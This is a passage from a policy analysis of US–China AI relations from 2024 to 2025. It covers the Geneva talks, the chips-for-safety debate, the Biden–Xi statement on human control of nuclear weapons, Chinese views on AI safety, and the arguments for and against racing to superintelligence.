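| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

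Each government made its complaint in a single sentence, but Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse of AI' by China*, opened with both complaints.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) attributes the failure to mismatched delegations. He says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The published delegation lists support only part of this. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, but he came with officials from the bodies that fund and regulate Chinese AI. Asia Society's analysts describe technical expertise as "sorely lacking in Geneva", apparently on both sides. The two governments named only their delegation leaders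 and listed everyone else by department, so the lists don't show which delegates knew how to test a model.

Singer's claim that the two sides expected different conversations has better support. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings and had worked on an earlier state visit by Xi, called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed the governments for arriving with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Geneva had no significant results, but maintained that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He has not said which areas, and neither government listed any in May 2024.

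### Why there was no second round

Helen Toner of CSET told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued, as quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. At first it looked as if they would. Geopolitechs thought a second round was likely because both accounts ended politely. A week after the meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) proposed human control over nuclear weapons as the next topic.

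Sullivan went to Beijing in late August and met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. They agreed to hold the second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), but it never took place. Wang also urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and technology. Sullivan defended the controls as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. He then told reporters, in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), that the two sides had not agreed on parts of this.

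The AI talks most likely ended after Geneva because the two governments still had no agenda they both wanted. This is an inference from what they did, since none of the negotiators has published a full account. The approaching American election gave Beijing little reason to invest in an administration with five months left, but it does not fully explain why the talks ended. At the same August meetings, the Chinese side agreed to a video call between the two militaries' regional commanders, a kind of contact it had cut off in 2022, so it was willing to make specific arrangements with the outgoing administration, though not on AI. Asia Society's explanation is that the channel ended because generalists ran it and then left office, but the same people were in office for eight months after Geneva without meeting on AI again.

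### Chips for safety

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States eases its export controls on advanced AI chips and China commits to stronger safety measures in return. He thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, though he does not argue the point at length.

The case for the trade is that offering access to chips would give Beijing a reason to send officials who could make commitments for Chinese companies. Washington cannot make a Chinese laboratory test its models, and in Geneva it was offering Beijing little besides conversation. Access to chips is the one thing China asked for at every level, from its diplomats up to Xi himself. The trade would also answer the complaint that Washington was asking for China's help with a technology it was trying to keep from China.

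The most serious objection is that Washington cannot take chips back once a Chinese company has them, whereas Beijing could let its promises lapse at any time. More chips would also help Chinese developers build more capable models sooner, so if Beijing didn't keep its promises, the deal would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Selling in stages, with each shipment depending on a step that inspectors had confirmed, would reduce this problem, but it would require reliable verification, which neither government has.

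Besides Sheehan's doubts about half-hearted concessions, another objection is that rewarding Beijing for precautions could encourage it to withhold those it would otherwise have taken for its own sake, so that it could trade them. A president who accepts the military case for the chip controls would also find it hard to relax them in exchange for a testing standard.

Allies have a stake too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their own industries around American chip policy and need it to be stable. It also describes how Trump has since relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. This weakens the military objection, since Washington has evidently decided it can accept some of those sales, but it also leaves Washington with less to trade.

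It is not clear that Beijing ever offered to cooperate on AI safety in exchange for looser chip restrictions. Both governments' accounts of the Geneva talks record a protest, either China's against the restrictions or an American equivalent, but neither records a proposal to exchange anything. Specialists who reject such a trade may be rejecting a deal that China had not proposed, and those who favour it do not know how much it would improve safety.

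### One sentence about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time while both were president. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons."

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving out early warning, intelligence analysis and the choice of targets. Nobody defined "human control", and the promise has no provisions for verification or further talks. The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", though both governments placed it in a passage on that subject. In the American account, the presidents also saw a need to improve AI safety and to develop military AI prudently. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets the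 two texts side by side, and neither point is in the Chinese one. The nuclear sentence is the only substantive commitment in both.

Some specialists had expected an agreement like this and considered it minor. A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that any deal with Beijing would be "low-hanging fruit". Washington gave up only what its 2022 nuclear policy review had already ruled out. Sullivan did not claim that the statement had removed a present danger, and said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

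The promise also does not cover the more likely ways in which AI could contribute to a nuclear war. As the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* explains, AI tools may distort the information that leaders receive and shorten the time they have to think. Commanders under pressure might choose from a list of responses drawn up by an algorithm. None of this would break the promise, because a human would still make the decision.

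Those who count the statement as proof that cooperation is feasible point to how hard it was to get. China had long avoided a direct commitment. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that it did not sign a text on the subject at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Sullivan says the single sentence took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language, so agreeing with Washington would put visible distance between Beijing and Moscow. With the Chinese government, he writes, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written before the statement, called even a nonbinding agreement ambitious because the two countries had barely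 discussed military AI.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) treats the Biden–Xi statement as evidence that major powers can agree on the subject. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) cites it as a sign of growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Biden and Xi's own commitment was weaker, since they did not mention how a launch would be carried out.

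Both sides of this argument are partly right, because the statement was diplomatically hard to reach even though it required no military sacrifice. It showed that Beijing could move on a subject its military had refused to discuss two years earlier. It is a poor guide to whether Beijing would accept a limit that reduced its capabilities. Reaching this statement took more than a year and the involvement of two presidents, so an agreement that required military sacrifice would presumably take much longer.

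It is also unclear whether the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear agreement. Concordia AI's researchers, in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, write that the May dialogue "produced" it. But RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reported that the talks did not cover decisions on nuclear weapons, and experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on the principle by early 2024, before the officials met. A better guess is that the statement came out of the contacts between Sullivan and Wang that prepared the presidents' meetings. If so, it is evidence for patient work by senior officials rather than for the Geneva format.

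### How Chinese views were changing

While Sullivan was in Beijing in August 2024, Matt Sheehan published *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, in which he traced concern about catastrophic AI risks through Chinese papers, committees and party documents. Sheehan (2024) argued that this concern had begun among elite scientists around 2020 and was now gaining some hold in the party leadership.

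His earliest example is Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao and his co-authors wrote that an AI system able to improve itself might far surpass human abilities, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Researchers abroad had made this argument for years, but it was notable coming from Gao, who advises the government and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

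Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, spoke about the dangers of AI more often and more urgently after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 he and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, warning that unchecked AI development could end in mass deaths or human extinction.

Sheehan thinks Chinese academics have a direct route to policymakers. Technology executives often dominate American debates on AI, but Chinese business leaders are less eager, and less able, to shape public debate. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and help develop its policies. Xue, for example, chairs the science ministry committee that issued ethical norms in September 2021, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used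 almost the same words.

This sequence fits Sheehan's account, but it does not prove that the committee influenced Xi. Party leaders had long called for AI to be "controllable", and Sheehan notes that they seem to have meant national control over the technology. The new wording was also not binding. Less than a year after Xi endorsed human control over AI in general, his government declined to sign the Seoul text on human control over nuclear weapons.

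Sheehan's most important document is the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. In July 2024 the leaders called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials often use it for censorship or cybersecurity. Sheehan therefore looked at where the sentence appears. It is in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is covered elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

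It was less clear which threats Chinese leaders had in mind. An official explainer listed jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", but left out the extreme risks that worry Western researchers. A later article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, came much closer to those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

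Sheehan added several other cautions. Beijing had reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration that had nothing to do with safety, including its fear of exclusion from international rule-making. Its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Chinese scientists also disagreed with one another. At a Shanghai conference that July, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Bowen Zhou, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. University groups wrote most of the technical papers, and the leading companies published relatively little, which is a serious gap if those companies are building the most capable systems. The start-up Zhipu did, however, sign international safety commitments in May 2024.

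He described the growth in research but did not count it, and Concordia AI's later count suggests that the growth continued. He proposed judging official intentions by whether Beijing created or empowered an institution to evaluate frontier systems. CnAISDA was set up the next year, but its role is only advisory, so China has only partly met that test.

### A thousand students

The scientists Sheehan followed are few and senior. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) asked 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University about AI. These two universities supply much of China's elite. Corvino and Li recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each one between 3 and 20 yuan.

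These students were much less alarmed than the professors. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) last among possible causes of extinction. Forty-three percent opposed a six-month global pause on large systems, and 35 percent supported one. Even so, 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

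Sixty-one percent of respondents disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 percent agreed. Advocates of engagement could quote this result, but the wording is ambiguous, because a student who doubted that AI would be safe under any circumstances would also have disagreed, without believing that cooperation would help.

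Corvino and Li warn that the results do not extend beyond two elite universities in Beijing. Respondents were anonymous but gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made them cautious. The questions on regulation and cooperation were the politically sensitive ones, and on both the majority matched the government's position. The comparisons with Americans are rough because many of the American polls were about a year older and some used different wording. The students' low fear of extinction is probably more reliable than their support for cooperation, because there was less of an official position on extinction for them to follow.

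### Concern without a channel

By the end of 2024, specialists had better evidence than ever of Chinese concern about AI risk, but less reason to expect much from official talks. Scientists and policy scholars had shifted the debate in China, while a department that manages relations with America led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. In the same week as the official meeting, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a deeper exchange outside official channels, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

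The Geneva delegates met two months before the Third Plenum, so they did not yet have the party's new language on AI safety, and a later delegation might have arrived with different instructions. Sheehan wrote that any exchange of safety techniques would first require both countries to recognise a common threat, and that this was closer than it had been a year earlier. But Chinese diplomacy showed little change in the months after the plenum. In August Wang left the date of the next round open, in September China did not endorse the Seoul text, and in November Xi agreed to one sentence.

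A less hopeful reading fits those months better. The party leaders had listed AI among dangers that Chinese regulators handle at home, like unsafe food and medicines. They could take the danger seriously and still see no need to discuss it with Washington, especially while Washington was withholding chips. Sheehan himself considered binding agreements "a long shot", and still did in 2026 when he proposed that the two countries work on AI safety in parallel.

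The nuclear statement's future was also uncertain. When a reporter in Lima asked whether he had any assurance that Trump, who had just won the election, would carry it out, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

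## How judgments about China entered the argument for racing, 2024 to 2025

While the Geneva channel lapsed, some prominent Americans argued that the United States should develop AI as fast as it could to reach the most powerful systems before China. On 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, a commission that advises Congress recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Most of those arguing for racing were technologists, executives and policy advisers. Few were China specialists, but they relied on claims about what Beijing wanted and how it would behave, which China specialists had been studying for years.

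### Four premises

The full argument for racing has four premises:

1. China wants the lead in the most advanced AI and could take it.
2. Beijing would not keep a bargain to hold back.
3. Nobody could detect cheating in time to respond.
4. A lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

People who objected to the 2023 pause letter on the grounds that China would not stop relied mainly on the first two. An agreement fails if either the second or the third is true, so a critic has to refute both. The fourth makes racing a way of reducing AI risk. Someone who rejects it may still want to race out of fear of Chinese power, but has no reason to expect racing to make AI safer.

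Leopold Aschenbrenner combined all four in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling systems more capable than people. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex mental work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on this thesis.

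Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins with the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. He argued that billions of automated researchers could compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. Much of the rest of his argument, including his view of treaties, depends on this estimate.

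### Was Beijing after superintelligence?

Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence about China concerned its ability to compete. He thought it could do so if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. American laboratories were well ahead in algorithms, but he thought their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal their methods or even a finished model.

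Aschenbrenner had little evidence about Chinese intentions. He described what would happen "if and when" party leaders woke up to AGI, which implies that they had not yet done so, and admitted, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." He listed the party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, its surveillance and its threats to Taiwan. Those facts are good reasons to fear a Chinese superintelligence, but they do not show that Beijing was trying to build one. He named no China specialist in the chapter. He recommended assuming that the United States would face a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". Military planners often prepare for the worst case, which is sensible when preparing carries little risk, but here the preparation was a race that he admitted would be dangerous.

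The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission consulted specialists, and the first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress fund a Manhattan-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability." Leading AI, cloud and data centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the defense secretary would give their supplies top priority in government orders.

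Earlier that year the commissioners had held a hearing on emerging technologies. CSET's testimony, published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered Chinese AI investment, the institutions behind it and how Beijing governs the technology. The commissioners drew on CSET's work in the chapter behind their recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They quoted Ngor Luong and two CSET colleagues, who had found that most of the state-backed funds meant to steer money into industries such as AI fell short of their goals.

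The commissioners' findings about AI were fairly reassuring for Washington. They judged that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They pointed to the State Council's 2017 plan and a 2024 initiative to spread AI through traditional industries as evidence of China's aims.

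The commissioners mentioned AGI only a few times in a report of almost 800 pages, always as part of the recommendation. Yet Jacob Helberg, who had co-chaired the hearing, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The specialists' evidence supported the weaker claim that China was competing hard in AI and spending heavily on it.

Tarun Chhabra, who had dealt directly with Chinese officials as joint leader of the American delegation in Geneva, did support the first premise. He later joined Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party sought dominance in technology and supply chains at America's expense and "does not seek complementarity or coexistence". His experience gives his testimony weight, although he was speaking for a company that competes with Chinese laboratories. Even so, a government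 can want dominance in chips, batteries and software without trying to build superintelligence.

Specialists who doubted the premise mostly accepted that China wanted to lead in AI, but they questioned whether it was pursuing superintelligence. Matt Sheehan had found in 2024 that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling behind as about safety. China's 2017 AI plan measured success partly by the output of the core AI industry, which was to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2030. A government can pursue that goal by subsidising chips and pushing companies to use AI, without gambling on a single system that surpasses people. Sheehan, Ding and Toner had all studied Chinese AI policy closely, and none had reported a state programme to build superintelligence.

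Their silence is useful but inconclusive evidence. The 2017 plan predates ChatGPT, and Beijing could have changed its aims without announcing it. China has also run a secret crash programme before. The commissioners recalled Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide, because it would probably need many advanced chips and a large power supply in one place.

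### Would a bargain hold?

Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments worried enough about AGI to want a treaty would also understand that a lag of a few months might be permanent. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, enough that neither could have gained a decisive advantage by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a cheater could win before the other side reacted.

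Washington would face the same temptation to cheat, so his argument applies to treaties between any two rivals and is not evidence that Beijing in particular would break one. It also depends on his estimate of how decisive a short lead would be. Pascal and Hwang had expected in 2019 that AI would improve weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. On that view, cheating would bring a smaller advantage and the other side would have time to respond.

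Advocates of racing could cite the PLA's two refusals to discuss AI risk with the Pentagon and the cover-ups that Drexel and Kelley described in 2023, while their critics could cite the nuclear statement. The cover-ups are most relevant to whether Beijing would report honestly, and a refusal to talk shows little about whether a government would keep an agreement it chose to sign. China and the United States had never made an AI agreement that required either to give up something valuable, so Beijing had no record of keeping or breaking one.

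*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also rejected a treaty to halt dangerous development, but drew a different conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had chaired the national AI commission, and Alexandr Wang was at Scale AI. They wrote that militaries want exactly the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless".

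Instead of racing or a treaty, they proposed deterrence through sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction:

1. One country approaches superintelligence.
2. Its rival sees that it will lose either way. If the first country controls the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the disaster reaches everyone.
3. The rival therefore disables the project, beginning with spying and covert tampering and moving on if necessary to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.
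4. Each country knows this in advance, so neither tries to dash ahead.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already roughly described relations between the United States and China. They criticised the Manhattan-style proposal, arguing that a compound full of chips in the American desert would be visible to satellites, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not sit idle while it was built. They expected that such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

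Hendrycks and colleagues were less negative about verification than the word "toothless" suggests. Sabotage works only if intelligence agencies can see a rival's project clearly enough to stop it in time, and agencies that can do this could presumably catch many treaty violations too. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accepted this. They suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a facility without revealing its secrets. They were more worried about enforcement, and predicted that states would break treaties unless someone threatened force.

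Baker and colleagues later concluded that verification is achievable with more research, so the third premise seems to depend on timing. In 2025 an advocate of racing could correctly say that reliable checks did not exist. Whether they would exist in time depended partly on whether governments funded the research, and a government that had already decided to race had less reason to fund it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on assumptions about Beijing, yet none of its 52 references is a study of Chinese AI policy. The closest are a news report about China's semiconductor fund, the commission's 2024 report, Graham Allison's book on the danger of war between the two countries and a history of Washington's debate in the 1960s over attacking China's nuclear programme. The deterrence it describes depends on Chinese leaders believing that superintelligence is possible and dangerous.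 Otherwise, they might neither sabotage an American project nor expect sabotage of their own. Sheehan's work suggested that some elite Chinese scientists held this belief, but that party leaders were only beginning to discuss large-scale risks.

Despite their pessimism about great-power rivalry, Hendrycks and his co-authors still saw room for limited cooperation with China. Washington had helped secure Russian nuclear material after the Soviet collapse because nobody gained from its falling into the wrong hands. They thought Beijing had a similar interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists. They also suggested an agreement not to publish models with the skills of an expert virologist.

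### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner's case for racing as a safety measure depended on the size of the American lead. With a two-month lead over China, American developers would have to rush towards systems far more capable than people. With a two-year lead, they could delay by perhaps six months at a critical moment to check that they could control the systems. Washington would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Beijing would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

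In October 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits to countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off giving up the competition. He described this as his "current guess" and credited the idea to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation. He cited no China specialist. In discussing the strategy, he used China mainly as an example of a failed prediction, since American policymakers had once expected trade to make it more liberal.

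Both men thought cooperation could come after victory. They predicted that Beijing would accept terms from a position of weakness, but the early nuclear age is a poor precedent for that. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control of the bomb, even though only the United States had one. Aschenbrenner cited the later nonproliferation system as a success, but the two superpowers promoted it together after both had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose permanently might also take greater risks, and Aschenbrenner himself worried about last-ditch sabotage.

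Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. For people who share his fear of losing control, an American system nobody can control is as dangerous as a Chinese one, so winning the race helps only if the winner knows how to keep the system under control, or stops to find out.

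A government may also be unwilling to use its lead in this way. The more firmly it believes that a few months are decisive, the harder it will be for it to give up six. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that fear of a rival could push officials to accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control. They contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists set the acceptable risk of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. Those scientists faced less of this pressure because Germany had already surrendered.

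### Three readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. R1 performed nearly as well as the best comparable model OpenAI had released, which was only a few months old. Toner, Xiao and Ding had reported in 2023 that Chinese language models were two or three years behind. American commentators drew three conclusions from R1.

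Some thought DeepSeek's R1 proved that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on a modest number of chips that Nvidia had adapted to fit the American limits, so the restrictions seemed to have pushed Chinese engineers to use hardware more efficiently. *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made a related argument about open models, which anyone can download and run. It said that because these models need less computing power to deploy, Chinese manufacturers could gather industrial data and improve their AI even if controls on training worked. This advantage differs from AGI, which the commissioners had wanted to race for in 2024.

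Others thought R1 showed that the controls were working. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Washington had also allowed sales of the adapted chips until October 2023, so R1 was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed. Amodei continued to defend the controls after the release. In an interview with ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider, he discussed the fact that DeepSeek's model would generate information about biological weapons. Chhabra later told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

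A third group concluded that the American lead was too short to use for safety work. This fits either view of the controls, since they might slow China and still leave a gap of only months. It weakens the fourth premise most. Advocates of racing could respond by calling for tighter controls and better security at American laboratories, while advocates of talks could say that the United States would need an agreement to get its safety margin.

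R1 alone could not show which view of the controls was right, because nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models over several years is better evidence, though it also depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. R1 also revealed little about Beijing's intentions. Liang said openly that he was aiming for AGI, but a hedge fund had financed his company, and his ambition did not show that the state had an AGI programme. Racing advocates could reasonably reply that the party might pursue AGI once a Chinese company had shown it was possible.

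### The race becomes official policy

Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, at a time when the Trump administration and Congress had little interest in regulating AI. In July 2025 the administration published its AI strategy, titled "Winning the Race". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) reported that officials presented AI dominance as a foundation of national security.

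The introduction, which three officials signed and the blogger Chiang reproduced, ends with the claim that "The AI race is America's to win". Its first two footnotes cite an executive order and a speech by Vice President Vance. The introduction presents the race as a fact that needs no support from specialists.

White House officials also meant something broader by "race" than Aschenbrenner had. *America's AI Action Plan* called for persuading foreign countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards, and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* reported that officials would also strengthen controls on advanced chips and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. This was largely a contest for markets and influence, and China was plainly taking part. That does not show that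 Beijing was racing to build superintelligence, but people who call both a race can easily take one as proof of the other.

Some people outside government still relied on the fourth premise. In 2026, Anthropic hoped that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

### Does talk of a race produce one?

Some critics accepted that a race was possible but thought its advocates were helping to start it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to eliminate the great threats of the twentieth century and concluded that leaders tended to treat them as threats to their own nation instead of to humanity, which justified exceptional measures and reliance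 on force.

With AI, this would work as a loop. American officials describe AI as a decisive weapon and try to keep its ingredients from China. Chinese leaders conclude that they cannot do without it and increase their own efforts, which American officials take as confirmation of their view. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2020 that misunderstandings did much to undermine trust, made a similar case in a 2025 paper on race rhetoric. He found little evidence that Beijing was racing towards superintelligence and thought that talk of such a race could undermine cooperation.

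Some evidence supports parts of this loop, including evidence from people who favoured racing. The commissioners wrote in 2024 that export controls, together with China's own ambitions, had spurred its chip industry to develop faster and spend more. In 2019 Gregory Allen reported that the American restrictions on ZTE had made Chinese leaders more determined to be self-reliant. A mistaken belief about a rival can also affect policy. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that helped justify a large military build-up, and new intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles.

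However, these are mostly reactions to policy, and it is hard to separate the effects of rhetoric from those of the restrictions. China was also pursuing technological independence long before the current argument. The commissioners traced this effort through national research programmes launched in 1986 and 1997 and a 2006 plan for domestic innovation. More careful American language would probably not have stopped Beijing from competing in chips or commercial AI. The critics' case is stronger on superintelligence, because the Chinese government had shown no clear commitment to building it and might still have been deciding.

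### What would count as disproof

Neither side set out a full list of findings that would change its mind. The tests below follow from their arguments.

| Premise | Evidence against racing | Evidence against its critics |
|---|---|---|
| China wants the lead | Beijing keeps putting its money and chips into industrial uses as AI improves | Beijing pools its best chips and researchers to build superintelligence |
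| Beijing would not keep a bargain | China keeps a costly promise that outsiders can check | China evades such a promise |
| Nobody could detect cheating | Inspectors reliably find training runs that others have hidden as a test | Inspectors miss them, or developers learn to train dangerous models on few chips |
| A lead buys time for safety | American developers are ahead, find a serious safety problem and carry on | They use their lead to stop and fix it |

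Governments could test detection without trusting each other, by hiding training runs at home and checking whether their own inspectors could find them. The second premise is harder to test, because China would first have to make a promise that required sacrifice, and advocates of racing generally opposed negotiating one until the United States had won. Evidence on the fourth premise might come only when a company or government had to choose between keeping its lead and accepting a delay, a choice that became a public issue in the slowdown debate of late 2026.

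## The search for narrow areas of cooperation, 2025

Advocates of racing doubted that Beijing would keep an agreement to hold back. Nobody could test this in 2025, because the two governments were not negotiating one. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office on 20 January, and three weeks later the United States declined to sign the joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Several specialists narrowed their question from whether the two countries could cooperate on AI risk to which subjects they could work on together, and how much each would give away by doing so.

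Imbrie and Kania had already warned in 2019 that helping a rival with AI safety might let it field AI weapons sooner. In 2024, *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, similarly warned that participants in private talks might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems could do.

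DeepSeek's R1 made the question of where to cooperate more pressing, because a Chinese laboratory only months behind the Americans could quickly use a leaked technique and could also build something dangerous itself. By 2026 some Chinese specialists were framing the problem the same way. Tsinghua CISS described the challenge as "not whether to cooperate but where" and suggested starting with misuse by non-state actors.

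### Common ground on paper

The policy paper *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) chose subjects by looking for those on which both countries had already written similar things. An academic version followed in May.

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including both government policies and companies' own rules, and read them in the original languages. Using the categories they had adapted from AGORA, they recorded which risks worried the drafters and which ways of governing AI the drafters favoured. They then graded the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak.

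They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects. Drafters in both countries worried about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, wanted to consult a wide range of interested groups, and saw a use for AI in improving safety.

A low grade is harder to interpret than a high one. It can mean that only one government cares about a subject, which is a real obstacle. It can also mean that neither has written much about it yet, which is common with new technology and may not be an obstacle at all. Siddiqui and colleagues also set aside subjects that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing quarrels, however similar the texts were. They sorted the remaining subjects by who should discuss them:

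- **Governments** should discuss national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors.
- **Governments and companies** should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).
- **Industry groups** should talk to Chinese companies about content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of media came from.
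- **Private experts** should take up new approaches to safety, especially those on which the two sides already have something in common.

Unlike interviews, this method does not rely on what Chinese officials choose to tell foreigners. But it measures only what people wrote, and in 2021 the MERICS analysts had found a wide gap between Chinese AI principles and practice. With only 14 American documents, a few texts could change a grade. The policy paper also came out on 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so its picture of American policy was out of date almost immediately.

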